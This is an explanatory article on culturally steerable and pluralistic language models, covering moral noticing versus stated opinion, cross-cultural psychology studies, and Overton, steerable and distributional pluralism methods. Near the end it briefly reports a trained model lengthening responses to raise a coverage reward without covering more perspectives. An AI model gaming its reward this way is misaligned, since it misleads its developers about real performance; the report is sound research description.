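# Culturally steerable and pluralistic language models: the techniques, and whether they reproduce what a culture notices morally

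## What is the difference between a culture's moral opinions and what it notices morally?

A culturally steerable language model can answer moral questions from the standpoint of a chosen culture, and a pluralistic one represents several standpoints. Researchers are interested in both because ordinary chatbots tend to answer moral questions from a narrow and mostly Western range of views. They try to widen or redirect that range by naming a culture in the prompt, adjusting the model while it runs, or training it further on cultural material. To test whether this worked, they usually compare the model's answers with survey answers from people in the relevant country.

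Surveys record what people say they think when asked. They are much less informative about what people notice before forming an opinion, that is, which facts of a situation strike them as morally important. Two societies could give similar survey answers but notice different things, or the reverse. So a model that matches a culture's survey answers might still be a poor guide to that culture.

### Where a model's moral outlook comes from

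Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well. Nobody labels this text for moral content, but moral attitudes run through its advice columns, court reports and arguments under news stories, and a model that predicts such writing well will have absorbed much about how the people who wrote it praise and blame. The model is then tuned on human preferences. Annotators compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the weights so that the model produces more answers of that kind.

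*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the people whose values shape a language model. The people who wrote the web text it is trained on influence it, mostly without knowing it. Annotators do too, though the project managers and clients who commission their work often decide which values count. Developers also influence the model, for instance when they define what makes a web page good enough to train on. The people who eventually use the model have little say.

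None of these groups is a fair sample of humanity. English and the countries where many people write a lot online are heavily overrepresented in the text. Because one set of weights has to serve everybody, preference tuning tends to favour whatever most of the annotators liked, even where a sizeable minority disagreed. One would expect this process to produce a skewed default without anyone intending it.

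### Opinion, verdict and noticing

Suppose that at a family dinner with guests, a young accountant says aloud that his uncle has miscounted the money collected for a cousin's hospital bill. Someone at the table might notice several facts. The cousin needs the money, and a wrong total may leave part of the bill unpaid. The count is inaccurate, and people who handle other people's money ought to get it right. The uncle has lost standing in front of guests. A younger man has corrected an older one. Unlike the colour of the tablecloth, each of these facts is a morally relevant feature, meaning that it counts for or against what the accountant did.

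A verdict is the final judgement that the nephew acted rightly or wrongly. Suppose a couple among the guests agree on the drive home that he should have kept quiet. The woman noticed the uncle's embarrassment in front of outsiders, while the man noticed that a nephew had corrected his elder. A researcher who recorded only their verdicts would conclude that they see the matter alike. But if there had been no guests, only the man would object. If the uncle's elder sister had corrected him in front of the guests, only the woman would object.

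People who approve of the accountant's correction can also have different reasons. One person thinks the accountant was right to speak because the cousin might not have enough money, another because the sum was wrong. If the family had already raised twice what the hospital asked for, only the second person would still see much reason for the correction.

Moral noticing is picking out, unprompted, which features of a situation matter morally. Individuals do the noticing, and a culture's pattern of noticing is how often its members pick out each feature. Suppose that in one town 70 people in 100 mention the uncle's embarrassment and 20 mention the inaccurate sum, while in another town 20 mention the embarrassment and 70 mention the sum. Both towns might still split evenly on whether the accountant did wrong. A model of the first town could reproduce that split perfectly while giving the reasons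 that are more common in the second.

A stated opinion, by contrast, is an answer to a direct question about values, typically a choice among survey options, such as whether young people should show more respect to their elders. Both members of the couple might well say yes, even though the order of age did not occur to her at the table. Their answers would show that they endorse the principle, but not whether it would come to mind in a particular situation.

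### Noticing as a step of its own

Since the 1980s, psychologists have treated noticing moral issues as a separate part of moral life, which they call moral sensitivity. The American psychologist James Rest divided the process leading to a moral action into four components. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews his account and the tests based on it. The first component, moral sensitivity, is a person's awareness of how her actions affect others and of the different responses open to her. The second, moral judgement, is deciding which response is right. The third, moral motivation, is putting that response ahead of other things she wants, and the fourth, moral character, is the strength to carry it out.

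In the dinner case, sensitivity includes the accountant's awareness that the remark will hurt and that he could have waited and spoken to his uncle privately. If neither thought occurs to him, he cannot take them into account, however good his judgement is.

Rest and his collaborators held that sensitivity comes "first" logically, but that the components follow no fixed order in time because each feeds back into the others. Someone who already disapproves of the accountant may look for features that justify that disapproval. Researchers also disagree about what sensitivity includes. Rest counted an emotional response as part of it. Some researchers include only the recognition of moral issues, and others also require the person to treat those issues as important.

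There is moderate evidence that moral sensitivity and moral judgement are distinct. One of the oldest tests of sensitivity is for dental students. They observe an exchange between a professional and a patient, take the professional's part, and explain what they would recommend. Raters then score how many of the ethical issues each student recognised. Jordan reports that these scores correlated with scores on a standard test of moral judgement at 0.51 among first-year students, but at only 0.24 among third-year students, which was not statistically significant. The third-year students also recognised more issues, which suggests that training in a field changes what people notice in it.

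People also miss many ethical issues. In a study Jordan describes, researchers showed television viewers a news story about a hit-and-run accident, then interviewed them with open-ended questions that avoided hinting at ethics. The viewers raised an average of 3.63 of 11 ethical issues in the story's reporting and mentioned fewer than two of the six parties it affected.

Of these instruments, the one on racial intolerance is the most relevant to the gap between opinion and noticing. Participants watch five filmed scenes and say what they see going wrong. Their scores were not significantly related to their scores on a separate questionnaire about their awareness and knowledge of minorities. However, scores on a later computer version correlated at 0.59 with a measure of attitudes to race and gender. So a person's opinions probably give some indication of what they will notice, but it would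 be rash to infer one directly from the other.

In all these tests, experts or a professional code determine in advance which issues a scene contains, and participants score by finding them. That is reasonable for dentists, but at the dinner table cultures may differ on whether the order of age belongs on the list at all, so a fixed list would assume the answer. Measuring what a culture notices morally means counting what its members bring up, without assuming that those who bring up more are doing better.

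The way researchers write their cases can also be a problem. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that a person who finds someone injured in the street sees at once that the injury matters and that the day of the week does not. The author of a tidy moral vignette has already done that sorting for the reader. A researcher who opens a description of the dinner with "a young man publicly corrects his elderly uncle" has more or less told the respondent what to notice.

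### Seeing what matters

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Moral Perception and Particularity*, Blum (1994) argued that moral philosophers had focused on rules, choice and obligation and neglected how a situation comes to look a certain way to a particular person. Someone may have excellent principles and reason well from them, but this won't help if she doesn't perceive that she is in a moral situation. In Blum's view, one of the most important moral differences between people is whether they notice the moral features of the situations they face.

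His best-known case takes place on a subway train. John and Joan are both seated, and a woman in her thirties is standing with two rather full shopping bags. John is aware that she is there, but Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. They need not hold different opinions. If asked, John would very likely agree that one should give up a seat to a person who is struggling, but the question does not occur to him.

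Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, separate two claims about moral perception that philosophers often treat as one. The bold claim is that people perceive moral properties themselves, so Joan would see that offering her seat is called for in roughly the way she sees that the bags are brown. The modest claim, which is all that moral noticing requires, is that people's attention tends to go to the ordinary facts that make a moral difference, such as a wince of pain, and that this affects what they then judge and do.

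Vance and Werner cite a fair amount of laboratory work for that claim. In one experiment, participants had to accept or reject divisions of money between themselves and an anonymous partner. When they had only a second and a half to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or at the other person's. The effect persisted when the experimenters randomly forced the order of looking on some trials, so attention seems to have partly caused it. With ten seconds to decide, the effect disappeared. Looking at payoffs on a screen is very different from noticing an uncle's face, but the result shows that what people look at first can alter a moral choice without any change in their values.

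### Feeling or concepts

Many writers think that emotion directs moral attention. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, argues that an emotion captures attention and holds it on its object while the person takes in more of the relevant facts. Someone angry at an insult may calm down when she notices the wry smile that came with it. Which things set off which emotions depends on how she was brought up. On this view, a guest who winces on the uncle's behalf will find herself watching the other guests' faces, and one who wasn't brought up to react that way may not look at them at all.

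Others emphasise learned concepts. Herman's *Moral Literacy* (1997) compares moral competence to reading. Nearly everyone can acquire it, but they do so through teaching within a culture and can exercise it only in a local idiom. Someone who can date the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Similarly, knowing moral facts is not the same as being able to recognise what matters morally in a situation. *Mistakes We Make* (2002), a doctoral dissertation on failures of moral perception, also attributes accurate perception to moral principles, moral concepts and skills for making sense of a context. A guest who has the concept of a slight to an elder can recognise one without feeling much emotion.

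The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because Hutton allows that some monitoring of the surroundings must come before the emotion, or the emotion would have nothing to respond to. That monitoring could involve concepts. *Psychologies of Moral Perceivers* (1998) takes a middle position, in which people rely on at least two abilities, one analytic and one embodied. The difference matters in practice for language models because a system trained on text has plenty of access to a culture's moral concepts, but if noticing also depends on feeling, the system would have to learn the effects of those feelings indirectly, from what people wrote.

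### The yardsticks

Researchers usually measure a model's cultural alignment against the World Values Survey (WVS), which a network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981. In each participating country, interviewers give the same long questionnaire to a sample of adults, commonly a thousand or more. Respondents say how important God is in their lives and whether most people can be trusted, and they rate how justifiable divorce and abortion are on a scale from one to ten.

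The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of this into a map with two axes. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds a few underlying dimensions in many correlated answers, to ten of the survey's measures. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end attach more importance to God, obedience in children, national pride and respect for authority, and are less accepting of abortion. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People towards the survival end put economic and physical security first and are warier of strangers, while those towards the self-expression end report more trust and happiness, sign more petitions, and are more accepting of homosexuality. Each country's position is the average of its respondents. Sweden is highly secular and self-expressive, while Japan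 is highly secular but nearer the middle on self-expression. A researcher can put the same questions to a language model, work out its coordinates, and measure how far it is from any country.

That convenience explains much of the map's popularity. But all ten measures rest on stated opinions or self-reports, and no respondent hears about an event, such as a dinner, and says what stood out.

Moral foundations come somewhat closer, since they classify the concerns that people bring to a case. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, set out the theory, which goes back to the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph. It explains moral judgement by five evolved psychological systems:

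- care, which responds to suffering and vulnerability;
- fairness, which covers reciprocity, proportion and justice;
- loyalty, or obligations to one's own group;
- authority, which concerns hierarchy, respect and social order;
- sanctity, which concerns purity, contamination and the sacred.

The cousin's need falls under care and the order of age under authority. The inaccurate sum is harder to classify. It could go under fairness, but none of the five categories clearly covers the view that accounts should simply be accurate.

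Researchers dispute whether these are the basic systems of moral psychology. Kilov and colleagues call the theory contested and use it only to make sure that their test cases cover different kinds of concern. They mention a rival scheme from Oliver Curry and colleagues, which sorts morality by the types of cooperation it supports and treats helping kin as its own category. Under that scheme, a family collection for a hospital bill is primarily a matter of kinship, whereas the five foundations would divide it between care and loyalty. The choice of scheme can therefore change which cultural differences a study can find.

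In part of the standard questionnaire for the foundations, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. These ratings don't show whether respondents would notice a consideration on their own, because the questionnaire lists it for them. Someone who would never have thought of the uncle's seniority can still give respect for authority a high rating after reading it there.

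### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

Almost all of this research uses country or language as a proxy for culture, mostly for practical reasons. Survey organisations sample by country, text comes sorted by language, and a researcher can easily prompt a model to "answer as a person from Egypt". No comparable dataset exists for, say, Coptic families in Upper Egypt.

A national average conceals differences of region, religion, class and generation, and it may describe hardly anybody. If half the people in a country would be indignant about the nephew and half would applaud him, the average response is mild unease, and a model tuned to that average would express a reaction that is rare there. Language matches culture even less closely than nationality does. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and Indians and Nigerians speak hundreds of languages between them. Besides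 changing the cultural standpoint, switching a model from English to Swahili may make it perform worse, because it has seen far less Swahili text. Neither nationality nor language describes emigrants and their children well.

The uncle and his accountant nephew at the dinner share a nationality and a first language, so a dataset labelled by country or language would put them in the same group. But the thirty years between them may better explain what the uncle felt when his nephew spoke up, and why the nephew did not expect it, than their shared background does.

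## Do people from different cultures notice different moral features?

People from different cultures probably notice different moral features, but there is less evidence for this than several decades of research on culture and morality would suggest. Most researchers have asked people whether an act is wrong or whether they have a particular duty, and fewer have asked an open question and counted what people mentioned.

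In a listing task, participants describe or explain something in their own words, and the researcher counts what they mention. In a rating task, the researcher supplies the items and participants score or sort them.

Only listing tasks measure noticing directly, because rating tasks, such as the moral foundations questionnaire, give people the considerations. Ratings are still indirect evidence of what people notice, since a guest at the family dinner who thinks the uncle's embarrassment is morally irrelevant probably won't look out for it. The human ratings in UNIMORAL, a multilingual collection of moral dilemmas, are also indirect evidence.

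### Harmless offences

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators argued that it does. They held that even young children distinguish moral rules from social conventions. For example, a child will say that hitting is wrong even in a country that allows it, but that ordinary clothes are fine at a school without a uniform.

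In 1987 Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller challenged this view with a large study in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. They presented 39 stories to Brahmin and low-caste adults and children, and to a comparison group of North Americans. Some stories involved harm or injustice, and others concerned food, clothing and sex roles. The main result, as summarised in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993), was that all the Indian groups treated the rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations, while the Americans regarded some of them as conventions.

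Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups weren't really judging the same acts. In one story a widow eats fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans didn't share this belief and saw only a meal. Perhaps both groups thought it immoral to wrong a spouse and disagreed about the effects of eating fish.

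That is a good objection to the claim that the two groups have different moral principles, but a weaker one to the claim that they notice different things. If a widow ate fish at a dinner in Bhubaneswar, people there would presumably notice and an American visitor would not, even if the two groups differed only in what they believe about fish. What a culture notices can depend on its factual beliefs as well as its values.

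Haidt and colleagues designed their study to avoid Turiel's objection by writing stories about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. The researchers interviewed 360 people in Recife, in Brazil's poorer north-east, Porto Alegre, in its wealthier south, and Philadelphia. Each city's sample had 30 adults and 30 children from well-off backgrounds, and the same numbers from poor ones. The well-off adults were university students.

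After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act was wrong and why, whether it hurt anyone, and whether somebody should stop or punish the person. They also described two countries, one where people often did this and one where they never did, and asked whether either custom was bad. The adult groups differed greatly in what they condemned, though not significantly in how much harm they saw. The table gives percentages for adults, averaged over the five offensive stories.

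| Adults | Would stop or punish the person | Wrong in any country | Reasons citing harm, rights or freedom | Reasons citing duty, respect or social role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63 | 70 | 15 | 29 |
| Recife, students | 35 | 26 | 37 | 21 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 57 | 64 | 23 | 32 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34 | 29 | 39 | 22 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63 | 63 | 16 | 31 |
| Philadelphia, students | 19 | 14 | 59 | 11 |

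The last two columns come closest to measuring what people notice, because participants gave their reasons in their own words. Haidt and colleagues sorted these reasons using Shweder's scheme, which distinguishes an ethics of autonomy (harm, rights and freedom), an ethics of community (duty, respect and social role) and an ethics of divinity (purity, disgust and sin). Poorer adults in all three cities mentioned duty and respect more often than harm and rights, while the students mentioned harm and rights more often.

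I̶t̶ would be a mistake to read these columns as a straightforward count of what people noticed.

The coders gave each answer one category, and they put any answer that mentioned harm under autonomy, whatever else the person said. Autonomy also included freedom of choice, so it would cover a student who defended the woman because it was her flag. Some people only restated the rule, such as that you're not supposed to cut up the flag, which doesn't show what they noticed about the act. A story about one strange act also gives people few features to notice, whereas the dinner has at least four.

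### What "immoral" brings to mind

Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, in *Immorality East and West* (2015), asked 609 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". The students had no story or list of options to work from. They produced 1,259 usable examples, which the researchers sorted into 46 categories.

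Stealing was the most common example in both Western cities, making up 18% of the examples in Vancouver and 14% in Melbourne. Killing was also among the ten most common categories there, but the Chinese students almost never mentioned it. In Shanghai the most common examples were littering (8%) and spitting in the street (7%), and another 5% concerned people who don't give up their seat on a bus, much like John in Blum's subway case. Students in Beijing often mentioned failures of duty to parents and betrayal.

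The researchers then compared each pair of cities by correlating how often each category came up. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cities had the same pattern of frequencies, and 0 would mean that their patterns were unrelated. Vancouver and Melbourne correlated at 0.89. Vancouver's correlations with Shanghai (0.07) and Beijing (0.17) were not statistically significant.

This is the strongest evidence here that different wrongs come to mind in different places. But the students were responding to a word rather than a situation. A student in Shanghai whose first example of immorality is littering might still notice someone stealing a wallet well before she noticed litter nearby.

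Two rating studies help explain the lists. In the first, 480 students sorted 26 of the behaviours into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of Canadians and Australians. The figures for killing a person were 42% and 81%. The other 58% in Beijing all called killing wrong, but said "immoral" wasn't the best word. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that they may have thought of it as a matter for the law. In the Confucian tradition, morality has more to do with cultivating character through considerate everyday conduct.

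In the second rating study, 443 Americans and mainland Chinese also rated how harmful and how uncivilised each behaviour was. Among Americans, the share who called a behaviour immoral correlated at 0.92 with its rated harmfulness. Among the Chinese, that correlation was only 0.27, while the correlation with incivility was 0.83. Yet the two groups largely agreed about which behaviours were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. The Chinese participants evidently recognised harm when asked about it, but didn't use it much to decide what to call immoral.

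### Other people's needs

Cultures may also differ over whether another person's need creates a duty. Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990), in *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, gave 400 Indian and American adults and children hypothetical cases in which someone failed to help a person in need. The cases varied in the seriousness of the need (life-threatening, moderate or minor) and the relationship between the two people. According to Haidt and colleagues' summary, almost all the Indians saw an obligation to help friends and strangers in a variety of situations, while North Americans saw helping as a personal choice.

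Every participant had read about the need, so the study can't show whether Indians notice needs sooner. An American might see at once that a friend is struggling and still think helping is a personal choice. But a person who believes that needs create duties has more reason to watch for needs. At the dinner, she might be the first to think of the cousin's hospital bill. Testing for this difference in noticing would require a case in which the need is easy to overlook.

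### Fish and their surroundings

Psychologists have measured noticing more directly in scenes with no moral content. Masuda and Nisbett, in *Attending holistically versus analytically* (2001), showed Japanese and American students short animations of underwater scenes and asked them what they had seen. The Americans concentrated on the large, bright, fast-moving fish, while the Japanese reported 60% more about the background, such as rocks, the colour of the water and small motionless objects.

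Richard Nisbett explains such results by a general difference in thinking style. He argues that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to context and relationships, while Westerners tend to think analytically, attending to separate objects. If this carried over to moral situations, a Japanese guest would take in more of the table when the accountant spoke up, while an American guest would look mainly at the accountant and his uncle.

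Eye-tracking gives the theory some support. According to *The Cross‐Cultural Interplay of Visual Attention and Artistic Design in Comics* (2025), Chua and colleagues found that North Americans looked at the main objects in a scene sooner and for longer than Asian participants did.

However, the difference seems to depend on what people are doing. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, showed underwater animations to 35 Canadian and 34 Japanese students and recorded their eye movements. When the students simply watched, the two groups looked at the fish and the background for similar lengths of time. The researchers then told a new group of 31 Canadians and 35 Japanese that they would have to describe each video for a minute afterwards. In this group, the Japanese looked longer at the background and the Canadians looked longer at the fish, and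 their descriptions differed in the same way.

The researchers had made the fish especially conspicuous, which may have hidden a small difference among the students who simply watched. But the result suggests that culture affects what people look for when they expect to describe a scene, and that it may have much less effect when they simply watch. Language models learn from descriptions people have written. If the pattern holds for moral scenes, cultural differences should be easier to find in those descriptions than in people's eye movements.

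Grammar may explain part of the difference. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, found that Japanese speakers reported more background than either Chinese or English speakers. If a shared East Asian style of thought explained the earlier finding, the Chinese speakers should have resembled the Japanese speakers. Their explanation is that the structure of a language can predispose its speakers to attend to some things before others.

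Senzaki and colleagues tried to allow for one possible effect of language, the order in which Japanese and English speakers usually introduce things. They counted any mention of the background in the first sentence of a description, wherever it appeared. On average, Japanese participants mentioned the background in 4.57 of eight first sentences and Canadians in 2.74. So word order within the sentence does not explain the gap, though other features of the language might.

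Attempts to repeat related findings have shown the expected difference on some tasks but not others. A multi-site study by the psychologist David Lacko and his co-authors did not find that Western respondents clearly preferred to think analytically and Eastern ones holistically. It would be unwise to use a general theory about East and West to predict what someone will notice at a dinner.

### Emotions that could direct attention

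Research on emotion suggests a more specific way culture could affect what people notice morally. *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) distinguishes two ideas of what a person is. On the independent view, common in the United States and much of Western Europe, a person is a separate individual with stable traits. On the interdependent view, relationships are part of who a person is. The paper's main example of interdependence is Japan, but it also includes African, Latin American and many southern European cultures.

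Shinobu Kitayama, Batja Mesquita and their collaborators applied this distinction to emotions. Engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, tie a person to others. Guilt is unpleasant, but it usually makes people want to repair a relationship. Disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, assert the separate self. Both groups include pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) had people in Japan and the United States report their emotions across many social situations. The Japanese tended to report feeling engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the Americans did the opposite.

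Shame and pride show how this could affect what people notice. Shame concerns how a person appears to others. A guest who readily feels shame, for themselves or for someone else, might check who heard the accountant's remark and how they reacted. Pride concerns a person's own merits, so a guest who values it might notice that the accountant got the sum right when his elders hadn't. If shame is more common in Japan and pride is more common in the United States, Japanese guests should be more likely to mention who was listening, and American guests more likely to mention the accountant's skill.

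The prediction fits Hutton's argument that emotions keep attention on their objects. But attention could also lead to emotion, since a person who habitually watches an audience will have more occasions to feel ashamed in front of one. We cannot tell which comes first from reports of how often people feel an emotion.

*Placing the Face in Context* (Masuda, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2008) tested whether culture affects attention to other people's feelings. Participants saw cartoons of a person surrounded by others, whose expressions either matched that person's or did not, and judged the central person's emotion. The surrounding faces influenced the judgements of Japanese participants but not those of Westerners. This is a rating task, but it measures noticing indirectly, because faces that people ignore can't influence their judgements.

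*Culture and emotion perception* compared how Canadian and Japanese families explained their judgements. Japanese parents referred to the emotions of background figures 16.4 times on average, and Canadian parents 5.1 times. The Japanese and Canadian children did not differ significantly. Japanese parents also mentioned the background figures more than their own children did, which suggests that people learn this habit as they grow up.

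Neither study tests whether a prevalent emotion causes the difference. The link is often an assumption. For example, *Do surrounding figures' emotions affect judgment of the target figure's emotion?* starts from the idea that North Americans see emotions as private and socially disengaged, and infers that they should pay less attention to bystanders' feelings. A difference in attention would fit that reasoning, but it would also fit explanations that don't involve emotion, such as good manners.

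Haidt and colleagues compared feelings with moral judgements by asking participants whether seeing each act would bother them. In the groups that mostly condemned the offensive acts, being bothered matched a person's view of whether the act was universally wrong in 70% of cases, while seeing harm matched it in 56%. In the more permissive groups, the figures were 55% for being bothered and 66% for seeing harm. So feeling seems to matter more to moral judgement in some groups than in others. But participants were judging acts already described to them in a story, so the comparison doesn't establish that feeling made anyone notice those acts.

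### Countries, students and translations

Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In Haidt and colleagues' study, poorer adults in Philadelphia and Recife were equally likely to want the offender stopped or punished, at 63%, while 19% of students' answers in Philadelphia favoured this. Haidt later wrote on his homepage that responses had varied much more by social class than between Brazil and the United States.

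That summary is fair for the adults but less so for the children. Among children from well-off families, 85% of answers in Recife and 34% in Philadelphia called for someone to stop or punish the offender. Class is also hard to separate from race in Philadelphia, where all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones were white. But the class difference among adults also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all participants were white.

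Religious outlook also matters. In *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 people aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In both countries, progressive participants reasoned more in terms of autonomy, and orthodox participants more in terms of divinity. Responses can also differ between cities in the same country. The lists of immoral behaviour from Beijing and Shanghai correlated at only 0.46, so a model that reproduced the Shanghai list perfectly would match the list from students in Beijing only moderately well.

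Student samples make these cultural differences harder to judge. Haidt and colleagues found that Brazilian university students were more inclined than American students to punish harmless offences, but they found almost no difference between poorer adults in the two countries. Interviewing only one of these groups would have changed their conclusion. Buchtel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their ratings with older adults recruited online, but their listing task used only students. The underwater studies also relied on students.

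Translation is a particular problem for the word "immoral". Buchtel and colleagues used the Chinese *bu daode*, and checked it with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who translated "immoral" freely, 15 wrote *bu daode*, and all of the other 31 preferred it to a word closer to "evil". This confirms that *bu daode* is the standard translation, but the two words can still apply to different behaviour. *Moralization East and West*, a comparison of Chinese, Americans and Lithuanians, starts from the hypothesis that Chinese people do not separate *daode* from *wenming*, or civilised conduct. If so, the Chinese students may have listed spitting and littering partly because *bu daode* also covers bad manners.

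The answers from Hong Kong suggest that translation doesn't explain everything. Students there completed the same Chinese sentence as students in Shanghai, but their lists correlated at only 0.15 with Shanghai's and at 0.58 with Melbourne's. However, many people in Hong Kong also speak English, and may use the Chinese word much as English speakers use "immoral". A researcher could avoid the word by showing people a scene like the dinner and asking what stood out, as Masuda and Nisbett did with scenes of fish.

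## What do Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism require of a model?

Suppose someone describes the dinner to a language model and asks whether the accountant was wrong to correct his uncle in front of the guests. People disagree about this, so the model has no single right answer. It could set out all the main views, speak for one of them, or vary its answer from run to run to match how people's answers vary. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named and formally defined each of these aims in *Position*, and later researchers have largely adopted their terms.

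### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The reasonable answers to a question form its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The Overton window of a question x is W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}, where Y is the set of all possible answers and R is the set of all pairs (x, y) in which y is a reasonable answer to x.

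A model has Overton pluralism if M(x) = W(x), meaning it presents every reasonable answer and leaves out the unreasonable ones. It can do this in a single response. For example, it might reply that some people would back the accountant because the cousin could otherwise end up short of money, and others because anyone handling other people's money should get the total right. It would add that some think he should have told his uncle privately, and others think a younger man shouldn't correct an elder in front of other people at all.

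Steerable pluralism adds an attribute a, which might be a culture, a philosophical school or a single value. The model's answer to question x, written M(x, a), must faithfully reflect a, meaning it is consistent with a or follows from it. If a user asks for the view of someone who puts respect for elders first, the answer should be that the accountant was wrong to speak up, and it needn't include the other views.

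Distributional pluralism requires a model to be as likely to give each answer as a population G is. If 60% of adults in the uncle's town say the accountant was wrong, about 60 in 100 separate runs of the model should give that answer too. Each answer can be completely one-sided, so nobody can tell from a single answer whether a model has this property.

### Whose window, and which population?

The definitions leave the hardest choices to whoever applies them, and they don't put a number on "significant swaths." Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and polling people again on which of these are reasonable, with some minimum level of support. They also allow developers to exclude answers themselves, for instance on grounds of safety. With a minimum of 10%, the view that a younger man should never correct an elder might count as reasonable in the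 uncle's town but not in the city where the accountant works. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests giving each group its own window instead of assuming that everyone shares one, which helps but still requires somebody to decide which groups get a window.

A developer of a steerable model has to decide which attributes users may choose, and will probably want to exclude some, such as hateful ones. Steering a model towards very broad attributes also risks stereotyping.

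The difficulty with distributional pluralism is choosing which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match, but don't answer. Researchers often use national survey samples because they are already available. The 2026 survey advises checking how the pollsters drew the sample, how they worded the question, when they asked it and how they weighted the answers.

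The aims can also conflict. If 5% of the town thinks a younger man should never correct an elder, a model with Overton pluralism includes that view in every response, while a model with distributional pluralism gives it in about one response in twenty. The Overton model also combines the views into much the same answer every time. Few people at the dinner would talk like that, so its distribution of answers would be far from theirs. The distributional model will repeat a popular prejudice as often as the population does. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet all the definitions, and think each suits different uses. Someone deciding whether to apologise to his uncle probably wants the range of views, while a researcher piloting a survey needs answers in the same proportions as the population's.

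Steering towards a culture is a mixed case because members of a culture disagree with one another. A strict ethical doctrine may allow only one faithful answer about the dinner, but several different answers could come "from the uncle's town". To judge whether a model has represented the town well, a researcher needs either an Overton window or a distribution of answers for it.

### Covering the window

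*Modular Pluralism* (2024) found that telling models to reflect diverse values gave no stable improvement and often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template. The researchers instead trained six small community models, each on news or social media text from the political left, centre or right, and had all six comment on every question.

A separate main model uses the comments differently for each kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it summarises them in one response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that. For distributional pluralism, it works out a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages these, weighting each set by its community's share of the population. Suppose older people make up 40% of the town and younger people 60%. If the main model condemns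 the accountant with a probability of 90% after reading the older community's comment and 40% after the younger one's, the combined probability is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

Modular Pluralism tested Overton coverage on a dataset that pairs everyday situations with values that bear on them. A separate program judged what share of the listed values a response expressed, and the paper's method raised this share by 68.5% on average. A developer can add a community model later without retraining the others, which is useful for cultures that the original system neglected. But the system needs a suitable body of text for each community, and its default communities differ in politics rather than culture.

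Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to do the whole job. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the model writes several responses to each situation. Each response contains a list of perspectives, which the program scores, and a readable summary of them. The reward has these parts:

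- coverage, the share of a set of reference perspectives that the list matches, worth up to 1.5 points;
- uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives left after merging near-duplicates, worth up to 0.3 points;
- format, worth up to 0.2 points.

The program compares sentences with a similarity model. It accepts a match only when a generated perspective and a reference are each other's closest counterpart and are similar enough, and it then removes both from further matching. Suppose there are four reference perspectives on the dinner, and a response lists three perspectives, two of which make the same point in different words, that the uncle was embarrassed. If that point and the third perspective each match a reference, coverage is 2/4 and uniqueness is 2/3. Training favours responses whose total reward is above their group's average.

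The method worked well by its own measure. When explicitly asked for many perspectives, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average coverage score of 27.3 out of 100. After training, it scored 47.2 without being asked. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, with the explicit request, scored 39.2, as did a version of Modular Pluralism. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward in a run with a smaller model, its responses kept getting longer but covered no more perspectives. They interpret this as an attempt to raise the score by length alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also warns that longer texts could inflate the coverage measure it uses for statements meant to bridge factions of lawmakers.

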